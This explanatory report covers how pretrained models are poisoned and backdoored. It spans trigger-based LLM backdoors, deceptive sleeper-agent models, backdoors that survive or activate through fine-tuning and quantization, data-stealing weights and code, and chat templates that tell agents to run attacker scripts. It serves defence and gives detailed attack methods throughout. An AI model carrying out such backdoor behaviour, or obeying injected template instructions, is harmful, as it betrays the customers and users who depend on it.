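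The backdoor survived. One trigger was a type of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's machines. When the 4-billion-weight agent made 32 attempts at each task containing this trigger, it ran the attacker's command at least once in 92.7% of tasks. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. Allowing 32 attempts raises both figures. If every task were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. But an agent in daily use makes many attempts, and the attacker may need only one to succeed.

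The larger models were more vulnerable, although all three had trained on the same amount of poisoned text. For the file-path trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. Some effect remained when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

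Work on fine-tuning in 2026 mostly supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-weight model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples, though near that number it depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so *SilentCall* is a weaker test of whether the share matters.

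Simpler backdoors took far fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was just the length of the input, 90 examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion weights needed 23 poisoned examples and one with 7 billion needed 15. The figure of 15 comes from only three runs, but it agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn a backdoor more easily.

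An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples it uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the model and the clean data the same, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments pick poisoned examples at random, so they may overstate how many a careful attacker needs. Finding a good set took a few hundred trial runs, but Muhamed and colleagues report that sets chosen in small runs also worked in full-scale ones, so an outsider could find one using only small runs.

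A customer therefore can't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit.

### Hashes for listed content

A maintainer can protect customers from swapped images by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image with the list. The customer's software hashes each file it downloads and discards any that doesn't match. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the downloading program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Hashes protect only customers whose software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the programs used to download them ignored the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none.

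Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A customer who insisted on a match would lose the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available images, even though websites often resize or recompress pictures for ordinary reasons. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass this check too.

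Hashes don't protect against pages that were malicious from the start. Most poisoned web text would fall into this category, because the attacker would publish it before anyone collected it.

### Records of where data came from

Records of who controlled a source can help explain why its content has changed. When Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks, they found that about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed since its release. These were too many to examine one by one, so they looked for domains that had both changed images and a new owner. In the 3.3-million-image dataset, one domain fitted this pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

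Ownership records made an otherwise impossible search manageable, but they work best against an attacker who takes over an existing source. If an attacker starts a new website and posts poisoned pages there, its ownership record will be consistent. For bought data, a customer can ask the supplier to record which worker wrote or rated each example. This would not prevent poisoning, but a customer who later finds a bad example could remove everything that worker wrote or rated and retrain.

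### Deduplication

Developers routinely remove repeated documents from web data, mainly to improve the model. This should stop an attacker from reaching the required number of poisoned documents by posting the same one 250 times. But it would have done little against the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which had only the trigger in common. Each combined a different opening with different random text, so software that removes identical documents would have kept all 250. Souly and colleagues did not measure this, but it follows from how they made the documents. An attacker could also use a language model to write varied documents with almost no effort.

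As a defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the same pair appears on many separate websites, so that an attacker would need to control many sites. The check would have to happen before deduplication, and it would exclude any pair that only one site had published.

### Filtering

Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. The gibberish documents should be easy to find, since a filter can measure how predictable a text is and reject the extremes. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were harder to find because they read like ordinary technical writing. A length trigger leaves no strange word to search for, although a filter might still detect wrong labels. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack that taught a model responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data, so searching the data for them would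 find nothing.

If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that removes 90% of them, the attacker has to publish 2,500. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker has to publish 25,000, which is still possible with generated text but more likely to attract attention. Filters also flag harmless documents. A dataset of 260 billion tokens, at 1,680 tokens per document, contains about 155 million documents, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them will flag 155,000. A developer could delete all of these unread and lose little data, but paying people to check every flagged document for the poisoned ones would be too expensive.

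Human review by Wikipedia's editors filters out malicious edits, with measurable results. Carlini and colleagues found that, among malicious edits that were eventually reverted, editors reverted about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, vandalism in the snapshot would therefore fall to about a fifth of its current level. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. Both estimates assume that editors can recognise the edit as malicious, and an attacker could choose articles that get little attention or languages with few editors.

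Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the documents first, while the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. The developer has this advantage only if it keeps the data and rechecks it when new attacks are discovered. A customer who downloads a pretrained model usually can't do this because they never receive the original data. Inspecting the model alone is harder, and Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another stage.

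## How pretrained models carry hidden behaviour into the customer's model

Harmful behaviour hidden in a pretrained model can survive fine-tuning, even when the customer has carefully checked the new training data. Fine-tuning mainly changes the weights in ways that reduce errors on the customer's examples, and those examples rarely contain the trigger that activates this behaviour. An attacker can also build a model that misbehaves only after the customer has adapted it, or one that memorises the customer's private data so that the attacker can collect it later.

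### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose, as a simplification, that a single neuron detects the trigger. Its output is

h = max(0, v·x + b)

where x is the list of numbers the neuron receives, v is its weights and b is a constant. The neuron passes h to the next layer through another weight, u. On inputs without the trigger, v·x + b is negative, so h is 0. If δ measures how strongly the loss responds to what the next layer receives, each training example produces these gradients:

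gradient for u = δ × h

gradient for v = δ × u × x if the neuron is active, and 0 if it is not

Both gradients are zero for examples without the trigger, so no number of these examples will change the detector or its connection to the rest of the model. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data, but this is too slow to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a shrinkage setting of 0.01, 2,000 steps reduce a weight by about 0.02%.

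In real models, a trigger usually activates many neurons, some of which also respond to ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning can damage a backdoor by accident.

Gu and colleagues tested this by acting as a customer who downloads their backdoored US road-sign model and adapts it to five categories of Swedish sign. The customer retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images and kept the earlier layers, which pick out shapes and colours. This was a common way to adapt image models, but the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the layers the customer kept. In some versions, the attacker had also amplified these neurons by multiplying their input weights before publishing the model.

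| Model the customer started from | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger reduced the honest model's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored model's by 13.3. Amplifying the neurons by a factor of 20 increased the backdoored model's loss to 23.2 points, but also lowered its clean accuracy to 68.3%, which was 4.4 points below the honest model's. The paper's text gives this last difference as 3%. A customer with no honest model for comparison might accept 68.3%. The attacker lost some control, however, because the retrained layers had never learned to connect the trigger to a particular label. The trigger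 made the model less accurate but didn't produce an answer the attacker had chosen.

### Backdoors designed to survive

Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found a way for the attacker to keep that choice. The attacker picks a class that the published model does not have but the customer is likely to add, such as the face of a particular employee. Let f(x) be the activations that an image x produces at the last layer the customer is expected to keep. The attacker trains the model so that

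f(any image with the trigger) ≈ average of f(images of the employee)

and then removes the employee from the list of possible answers before publishing the model. When the customer adds that employee, the new layers learn to attach the employee's name to this pattern of activations, and the trigger produces the same pattern. Anyone who tests the published model for a suspicious label will find nothing, because it does not yet have the label. The attack depends on the customer keeping the right layers and adding the right class. Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and only retraining more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, at a possible cost in accuracy.

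Customers who adapt language models often train all the weights, so the attacker cannot rely on frozen layers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, prepared the backdoor for this by taking the customer's training into account. Let g_c be the gradient of the customer's loss and g_a the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is low when the backdoor works. One step of the customer's training, with step size η, changes the attacker's loss by approximately

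−η × (g_a · g_c)

If the product g_a · g_c is negative, the customer's step raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for negative values while planting it:

attacker's objective = backdoor loss + λ × max(0, −g_a · g_c)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker does not have the customer's data, but can estimate g_c from a public dataset for a similar task. Kurita and colleagues also used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers and edited the numbers that represent them inside the model. The customer's text hardly ever contains these strings, so fine-tuning hardly changes those numbers.

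In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether safety training would remove a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave 2024. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) recounts that such behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment did not measure how often backdoors occur.

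### How much of a backdoor remains

Later experiments give very different answers, partly because the customer's training differs. The table puts four of them side by side.

| Hidden behaviour | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals confidential instructions when the input is long enough (*MetaBackdoor*) | Sorting news articles by topic | Success fell from as much as 100% to about 40% |
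| Runs the attacker's command when a certain file path appears (Hu and colleagues) | Clean examples that turned the raw model into an agent | The command ran at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tasks |
| Answers in German after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Answering German questions in English | Almost nothing |
| Misreads road signs (Gu and colleagues) | New final layers for Swedish signs | The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points |

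The attacks were measured too differently to rank, but only the German backdoor nearly disappeared. It was also the only one followed by training that directly opposed the hidden behaviour.

The confidential instructions in *MetaBackdoor* are the system prompt, which a company places before each user's message to tell the model how to act. The poisoned examples contained only ten system prompts, but the model learned to copy whichever one was in use, including random strings that were not in its training data. It could therefore leak instructions that a company wrote after downloading it. The company's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, since the backdoored model sorted 91.55% of news articles correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 91.68% for a clean model.

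All four experiments used a limited amount of later training, but many companies update a model repeatedly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a harder test. The researchers plant a backdoor using film reviews, try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on a clean version of the same reviews, and then fine-tune the model again on programming and mathematics problems.

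How well a backdoor works also depends on how the attacker plants it. Li and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on earlier language models by editing their weights directly were much less effective on modern open ones.

### Adapters and merged models

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to the original weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + B × A

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. An adapter this small can hold a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, backdoors triggered by input length had a 100% success rate in a model with 4 billion weights when trained with adapters of rank 8, 16 or 32, compared with 96.9% when all the weights were trained. *Model-as-a-Trojan* used an adapter to plant behaviour that depends on which software tools the model has available, so nobody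 has to type a trigger.

A customer who downloads an adapter can merge it into the model by computing the combined weights W once and saving the result. The merged file contains only ordinary weights, so the customer can separate the adapter again only if they kept a copy of it or of the original model.

People also merge two fine-tuned versions of the same base model to combine their skills. If D₁ and D₂ are the changes that fine-tuning made to the base weights, a simple merge is

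W = W₀ + a × D₁ + (1 − a) × D₂

where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a backdoor in the first model enters the merged one at half strength. This may or may not be enough to activate it, because a neuron that stays silent below a threshold does not respond in proportion to its input. An attacker who expected a merge could exaggerate the change beforehand, much as Gu and colleagues amplified their trigger neurons. Tests of the two original models therefore do not cover the merged model, and the customer has to test that separately.

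### Models that misbehave after fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack triggered by the customer's own fine-tuning. The published model behaves normally until the customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. It then starts to insert advertisements, comply with harmful requests or refuse reasonable ones, without any input from the attacker.

To build such a model, the attacker simulates the customer. At each training step, the attacker's program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on a public set of general instructions, and measures how far the copy is from the harmful behaviour. It then adjusts the original model to reduce the total of three terms:

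total = λ₁ × difference between the original and a well-behaved model

+ λ₂ × harmful-behaviour loss of the fine-tuned copy

+ λ₃ × harmful-behaviour loss after small random changes to the weights

The λ values set the balance between the first term, which keeps the published model harmless, and the second, which makes fine-tuning bring out the behaviour. The random changes represent the ways a real customer's training might differ from the simulation, and the attack was much weaker without them.

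The table shows the results for two of these behaviours after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker wanted Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, to name a fast-food company in its answers and Llama-3.2-3B to comply with harmful requests.

| Customer's fine-tuning data | Answers with the advertisement, attacked Phi-2 | Harmful requests answered, honest Llama | Harmful requests answered, attacked Llama |
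|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.3% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical research questions | 43.8% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

A Phi-2 model that had not been attacked never produced the advertisement. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the unattacked Llama model's safeguards, so a customer who noticed the attacked model complying with harmful requests could mistake sabotage for a known side effect of fine-tuning. Training on general instructions prevented the advertising, apparently because it taught the model to answer normally. Excessive refusal was the hardest behaviour to produce, for much the same reason, and affected at most 25% of reasonable requests.

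Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements are less clear than their claim that the attack is robust to the customer's choices. They tested the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B under different settings. With the main settings, it succeeded on 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the data. When the customer trained only a low-rank adapter, this fell to between 0.2% and 9%. Raising or lowering the learning rate reduced it to less than 5%, and changing the optimizer also nearly eliminated it. After 10,000 steps of training, the attack still succeeded on 8% to 31% of answers. However, the settings that worked best for the attack are close to the defaults in a popular Hugging Face training program, so many customers would use them without thinking.

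The attack also made the published models worse at some tasks. Phi-2's score on a set of school science questions fell from 76.3% to 66.5%. A customer could notice the drop by comparing the download with the original Phi-2, but not if the attacker presented the download as a new model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion weights because simulating the customer takes so much computing power.

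Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing for safety again after fine-tuning, since published test results describe only the model before it. The hidden behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run could reveal it. Adding random noise to a copy of the model or compressing it takes less compute and can bring out the behaviour without any fine-tuning. These tests work well for advertisements and refusals because these behaviours occur in response to ordinary questions. But the researchers also made a version that inserts its text only when a certain keyword is present, and a customer would have to guess the keyword to detect it.

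### BadBone and prompt learning

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that targets customers who adapt an image model without changing its weights. These customers use visual prompt learning, which adds a border of coloured pixels to every image. The customer trains only this border, called the prompt, until the unchanged model gives useful answers. The customer also needs a label mapping, which assigns some of the model's original categories to the new ones. For example, the first ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories might stand for the ten kinds of object the customer wants to recognise.

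The BadBone backdoor needs both a learned prompt and a trigger, in this case a small white square. The attacker supplies the model and never touches the customer's prompt, so the model has to work with a prompt the attacker hasn't seen. To achieve this, the attacker repeats two stages:

1. Keep the model fixed and learn a prompt, as the customer would, on images similar to the customer's.
2. Keep that prompt fixed and fine-tune the model on images with the trigger and the attacker's label, images without the trigger and their correct labels, and images from the original ImageNet task.

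Two rounds took about 11.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. The table gives results for ResNet50, a widely used image model, after a simulated customer learned its own prompt.

| Customer's task | Attack success, backdoored model | Attack success, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Clean accuracy, honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 98.7% | 12.4% | 91.0% | 51.6% |
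| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.2% | 23.0% | 93.2% | 57.9% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 96.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 75.7% |

The backdoored model was far more accurate than the clean one because the attacker had already trained it on similar images, so a customer comparing several downloads would probably prefer it. The only warning sign was a drop in ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to about 72%. A customer who knew the usual figure for ResNet50 might notice, but few would retest the model on ImageNet.

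Without a prompt, the trigger had no measurable effect. When Yang and colleagues put it on ImageNet's test images, the CIFAR-10 version of the backdoored model gave the attacker's label 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean model. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories makes up 0.10% of the test images, so a model that ignored the trigger would be expected to give that label about as often. This figure is not directly comparable with the 98.7% after prompt learning, because the tests used different images and different sets of labels.

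The attack can still work when the customer uses a different kind of prompt from the one the attacker prepared it with. In tests on the smaller ResNet18, it succeeded 97.3% of the time when the prompt was a patch in a fixed position instead of a border. The attacker's images can also come from another dataset, as long as they resemble the customer's. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with a different set of everyday objects, it succeeded 97.6% of the time. When they used photographs of faces, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of clean images correctly, so no customer would have kept it. The attacker also needs the customer to follow the recommended label mapping, which Yang and colleagues argue a customer without much expertise would do.

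They then tried six published defences on the six CIFAR-10 models, which were a targeted and an untargeted version of each of three networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT).

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that makes the model give one label | Judged all six models clean, with scores of 1.03 to 1.45 against a threshold of 2 |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger | Judged all six models clean |
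| MNTD | Trains 50 classifiers to recognise backdoored models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each BiT model, but only 2% to 40% flagged each ResNet model |
| NAD | Fine-tunes on clean data, then transfers what the fine-tuned copy learned | On the targeted ResNet50, attack success went from 98.7% to 99.1% and clean accuracy from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Removes parts of the network that react too strongly to small changes | On the targeted ResNet18, suppressed the backdoor but cut clean accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1% |
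| D-BR | Identifies suspicious examples and trains the model to forget them | On the targeted ResNet18, left the backdoor in place and cut clean accuracy from 77.5% to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the backdoor being inactive without a prompt. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise explains that the clean scans were run before the backdoor was activated. This could explain why NAD and D-BR failed, because Yang and colleagues applied them before adding a prompt. But they ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the adapted model, which already included the prompt, so those scanners must have failed for another reason.

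CLP may also have worked better than Yang and colleagues conclude. They count it as a failure because accuracy fell to 52.1%, but an honest ResNet18 reached only 54.1% on the same task in their other experiments. CLP may mostly have removed the extra accuracy that came with the attack. If so, the customer would have ended up with roughly the model an honest supplier would have provided.

Prompt learning is less common than ordinary fine-tuning, and Help Net Security notes that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The experiments matter mainly as evidence that testing the downloaded model can miss behaviour that the customer's own adaptation activates.

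### Compression to lower precision

Customers often compress a model to save memory. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the model's size by three quarters. This compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values, so many slightly different models become identical when compressed.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) shows how an attacker can build a model that is harmless at full precision and harmful after compression. Suppose the compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so that any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker first trains a harmful model and records how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then trains the harmful behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range. Moving a weight from 0.31 to 0.26 can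 change the full-precision model's behaviour, but both values round to 0.3. When the customer compresses the model, the rounding therefore restores the harmful version.

Real compression methods use more complicated rules, and an attacker has to prepare for the ones customers are likely to use. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. One possible defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them, so that some cross into a neighbouring range. Too much noise makes the model less accurate. The customer should test the compressed model, because a good result at full precision does not show that the compressed version is safe.

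### Weights that record the training data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants to influence what the customer's model does. A pretrained model can also help its supplier steal the data used to fine-tune it, even if the customer trains on its own machines and never shares the data. The supplier extracts the information from the finished model.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, did this by altering the pretrained weights so that some neurons store individual training examples. If such a neuron has weights w and a constant b, and one example x activates it, a simple training step of size η changes them as follows:

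change in w = −η × δ × x

change in b = −η × δ

Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the example as it reached the neuron. The attacker published the original values of w and b, so needs only the values after fine-tuning. To stop later examples from overwriting the stored one, the attacker sets up the neuron so that its first update switches it off.

Each of these traps can hold one example, so the number of traps limits how much the attacker can steal. If two examples in a batch activate the same trap, their values mix. The attack is easiest when the customer publishes its fine-tuned weights. Otherwise, according to *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker must at least be able to feed arbitrary numbers into the model's first layer and see its raw outputs, which a public chatbot would not allow.

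Differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise, reduces this leakage. But developers often choose weak settings to preserve accuracy, assuming that real attacks will fall far short of the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr showed that a corrupted pretrained model can bring an attack close to that maximum. A customer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore needs stronger settings, which add more noise and make the model less accurate.

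### Models trained to repeat customers' questions

Zhang and colleagues' attack recovers a customer's private training questions using only the access to the finished model that any user has. The supplier first trains a language model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a question it has seen in training. The customer fine-tunes this model on private questions and answers and offers it to the public. When the attacker sends the secret instruction, the model repeats the customer's questions, even though the supplier trained it to repeat only other questions.

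The instruction includes the word the question should begin with. This makes a systematic search of a dataset practical, because most questions start with one of a small number of words. Zhang and colleagues counted 797 different opening words in 50,000 examples from a public dataset. The supplier also trains the model to decline when it has seen no question starting with the given word. The attacker samples many answers for each word and discards words for which the model usually declines or rarely repeats an answer.

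When the attacker knew nothing about the customer's data, the attack recovered at most 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker already knew the opening words. The tests used models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, and the planted behaviour barely changed their scores on ordinary benchmarks. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on a test of general knowledge with or without it. The attacker does not get the customer's answers, but Zhang and colleagues consider the questions more valuable because another model can usually supply the answers.

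The customer can check for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training questions and seeing whether it does so suspiciously well. They can also fine-tune for longer to weaken the backdoor, or use differential privacy. In tests, none of these defences stopped the attack without making the model much less useful.

Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to a default setting in several fine-tuning programs, which trains the model to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers and so encourages it to memorise the questions. As another precaution, a customer can usually change this setting to train the model to predict only the answers. This should remove much of what the attack depends on, though the model still reads the questions during training.

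### Malicious model code

Many published models come with program files that define how the model calculates its outputs. A customer who runs these files gives the supplier's code access to the training data during training. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such code to steal passwords, access keys and identity numbers. Malicious code could also attack the computer directly, but in their scenario the computer has no internet connection, so the secrets can leave only inside the finished model.

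The attack is useful for stealing secrets that a model would otherwise be unlikely to memorise, such as a random access key that may appear only once. In one of the test datasets, such secrets made up about 0.37% of the content. The hidden code searches the text passing through the model for patterns typical of keys and numbers. It pairs each secret it finds with a code phrase and trains the model repeatedly on the pair. Once the customer offers the model to the public, the attacker enters the code phrases and collects the secrets. Each secret comes with a short check value computed from it, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model has made up.

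The training log is little help in detecting the malicious code. The code adds a term to the loss that is always zero but still produces a gradient, so it changes the weights without adding to the reported loss. The altered weights may affect the loss at later steps, but the customer would need a clean run for comparison to notice.

Li, Zhou and colleagues added artificial secrets to the datasets, which contained too few real ones. They report that they recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the customer trained a low-rank adapter. They also report that the attack got past safety filters, code reviews and a check for unusual text, with only a limited loss of accuracy on the customer's task.

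A customer can avoid this particular attack by loading the weights into code from a source it already trusts, if that code supports the model's design. But nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required the supplier's own code when Li, Zhou and colleagues checked. Removing secrets from the data before training would also prevent the code from stealing them, but companies often miss some. In 2024, South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

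## How model files are tampered with, and what signatures and records can prove

A downloaded model can contain ordinary malware as well as a backdoor in its weights. A backdoor changes the model's answers when a trigger appears in the input. Malware attacks the computer that opens the download, and it can steal passwords before the model runs. It works even if the weights are sound or missing.

Malware and learned backdoors also need different checks. Malware has to be present as program code or as a command that someone will run, so a scanner can search for it. A learned backdoor is a pattern in the weights, and Verma and Patel explain in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that it contains none of the text or functions a code scanner looks for. Malware can also be hidden in the weights. In EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that they describe, researchers stored a program in the least significant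 digits of a model's weights, with little effect on the model's performance. This is still malware rather than a learned backdoor, because the model never uses the program, and other software has to extract and run it.

### How loading a model can run code

Files in some formats can run code as soon as someone opens them. Older PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so a program that loads the file may run whatever code the file's author chose. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only numbers and a table that describes them.

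A safe format for the weights does not help if the model also needs its supplier's program files. Those files run with the same access as the customer's own software, as in the attack that stole secrets during fine-tuning. Hugging Face's libraries normally won't run them unless the user gives permission through a setting called `trust_remote_code`.

In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran showed that this safeguard could fail in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Developers install it nearly 200,000 times a day. Affected versions first fetched a model's configuration file and checked whether it called for custom code. They then fetched the other files and determined which code to load, using slightly different rules. Any code that only the second stage detected ran without the user's permission. In one variant,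 the attacker only had to give a file a name that the first stage missed. The model still worked normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

Another variant depended on timing. An attacker who controlled a repository, the folder in which a hub stores a model, could change the configuration between the two requests. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so an attacker could hardly hope to hit one particular download. A popular model offers many chances, however. Suppose it gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly. The average number in the gap at any moment is

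10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035

An attacker who made a brief change 29 times would therefore expect to catch about one customer, and could undo each change immediately afterwards.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0 at the end of April 2026, six weeks after Zafran reported them. Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. It could let an attacker change the custom code just after the user had approved it. The library prints a warning when this happens but still runs the new code. A customer can prevent this by pinning the model, which means requesting a specific version by its hash instead of the latest one. Pinning doesn't help if that version is already malicious.

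Language models also come with a chat template, a short program that combines the user's messages and any system prompt into the text the model reads. Whoever writes the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes templates that attackers used this way. When a trigger phrase appeared, one template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. The weights are unchanged and replacing the template removes the behaviour, although a user might mistake it for a learned backdoor.

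The company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that hides instructions in a model's template in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later measured it on 18 models. Changing the file format doesn't prevent this attack, because models in Safetensors format have the same kind of template in a separate file.

### Impersonated and abandoned accounts

An attacker can also upload malware under a name that resembles a trusted one. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that an account called Open-OSS copied the model's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script first printed fake training output to look like a genuine loader. On Windows, it then fetched a program that stole browser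 passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Even a real download would not prove that anyone ran the script, so the download count is weak evidence of the number of victims. Popularity is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

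A genuine address can also become dangerous later. If an author deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the same name, software that still requests the old account's model may download the new owner's files. A customer who has pinned a version should get an error instead, because the new owner's files will not match the old hash.

### Counting malicious models

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. By the next day, they had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times. All five contained models in the GGUF format. A GGUF file specifies where its model data ends, and loading software ignores anything after that point. An account called Mir2k hid a Windows program in this space that gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

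The program could not start by itself. On the day of the scan, Mir2k changed the chat templates of its two models so that every answer began with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The other three models came from a second account, timdedid, and used the template attack on agents. Their trigger was the phrase "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

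Hugging Face's figure of 2,428 counts downloads, not infected computers, and one person may account for several. The two Mir2k models made up 1,946 of the total, and ThreatRoundup notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the template that would get someone to start it. Even with the later template, the user had to run the command.

The rate of malicious models depends heavily on what the researcher counts. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the rate among those is about 15 times higher. Verma and Patel cite a much larger count by JFrog, which sells software security tools.

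| Count | Malicious | Total | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all model repositories | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | 5 | 226,310 | 22 |
| JFrog, models containing malicious code | 400 | over 1 million | under 400 |

Düzgün's tool is built to find bad templates and hidden data in GGUF files, whereas JFrog counted malicious code. The counts also come from different dates. The figure of 1.5 per million covers only what one researcher's method found on one day, and the true rate could be much higher.

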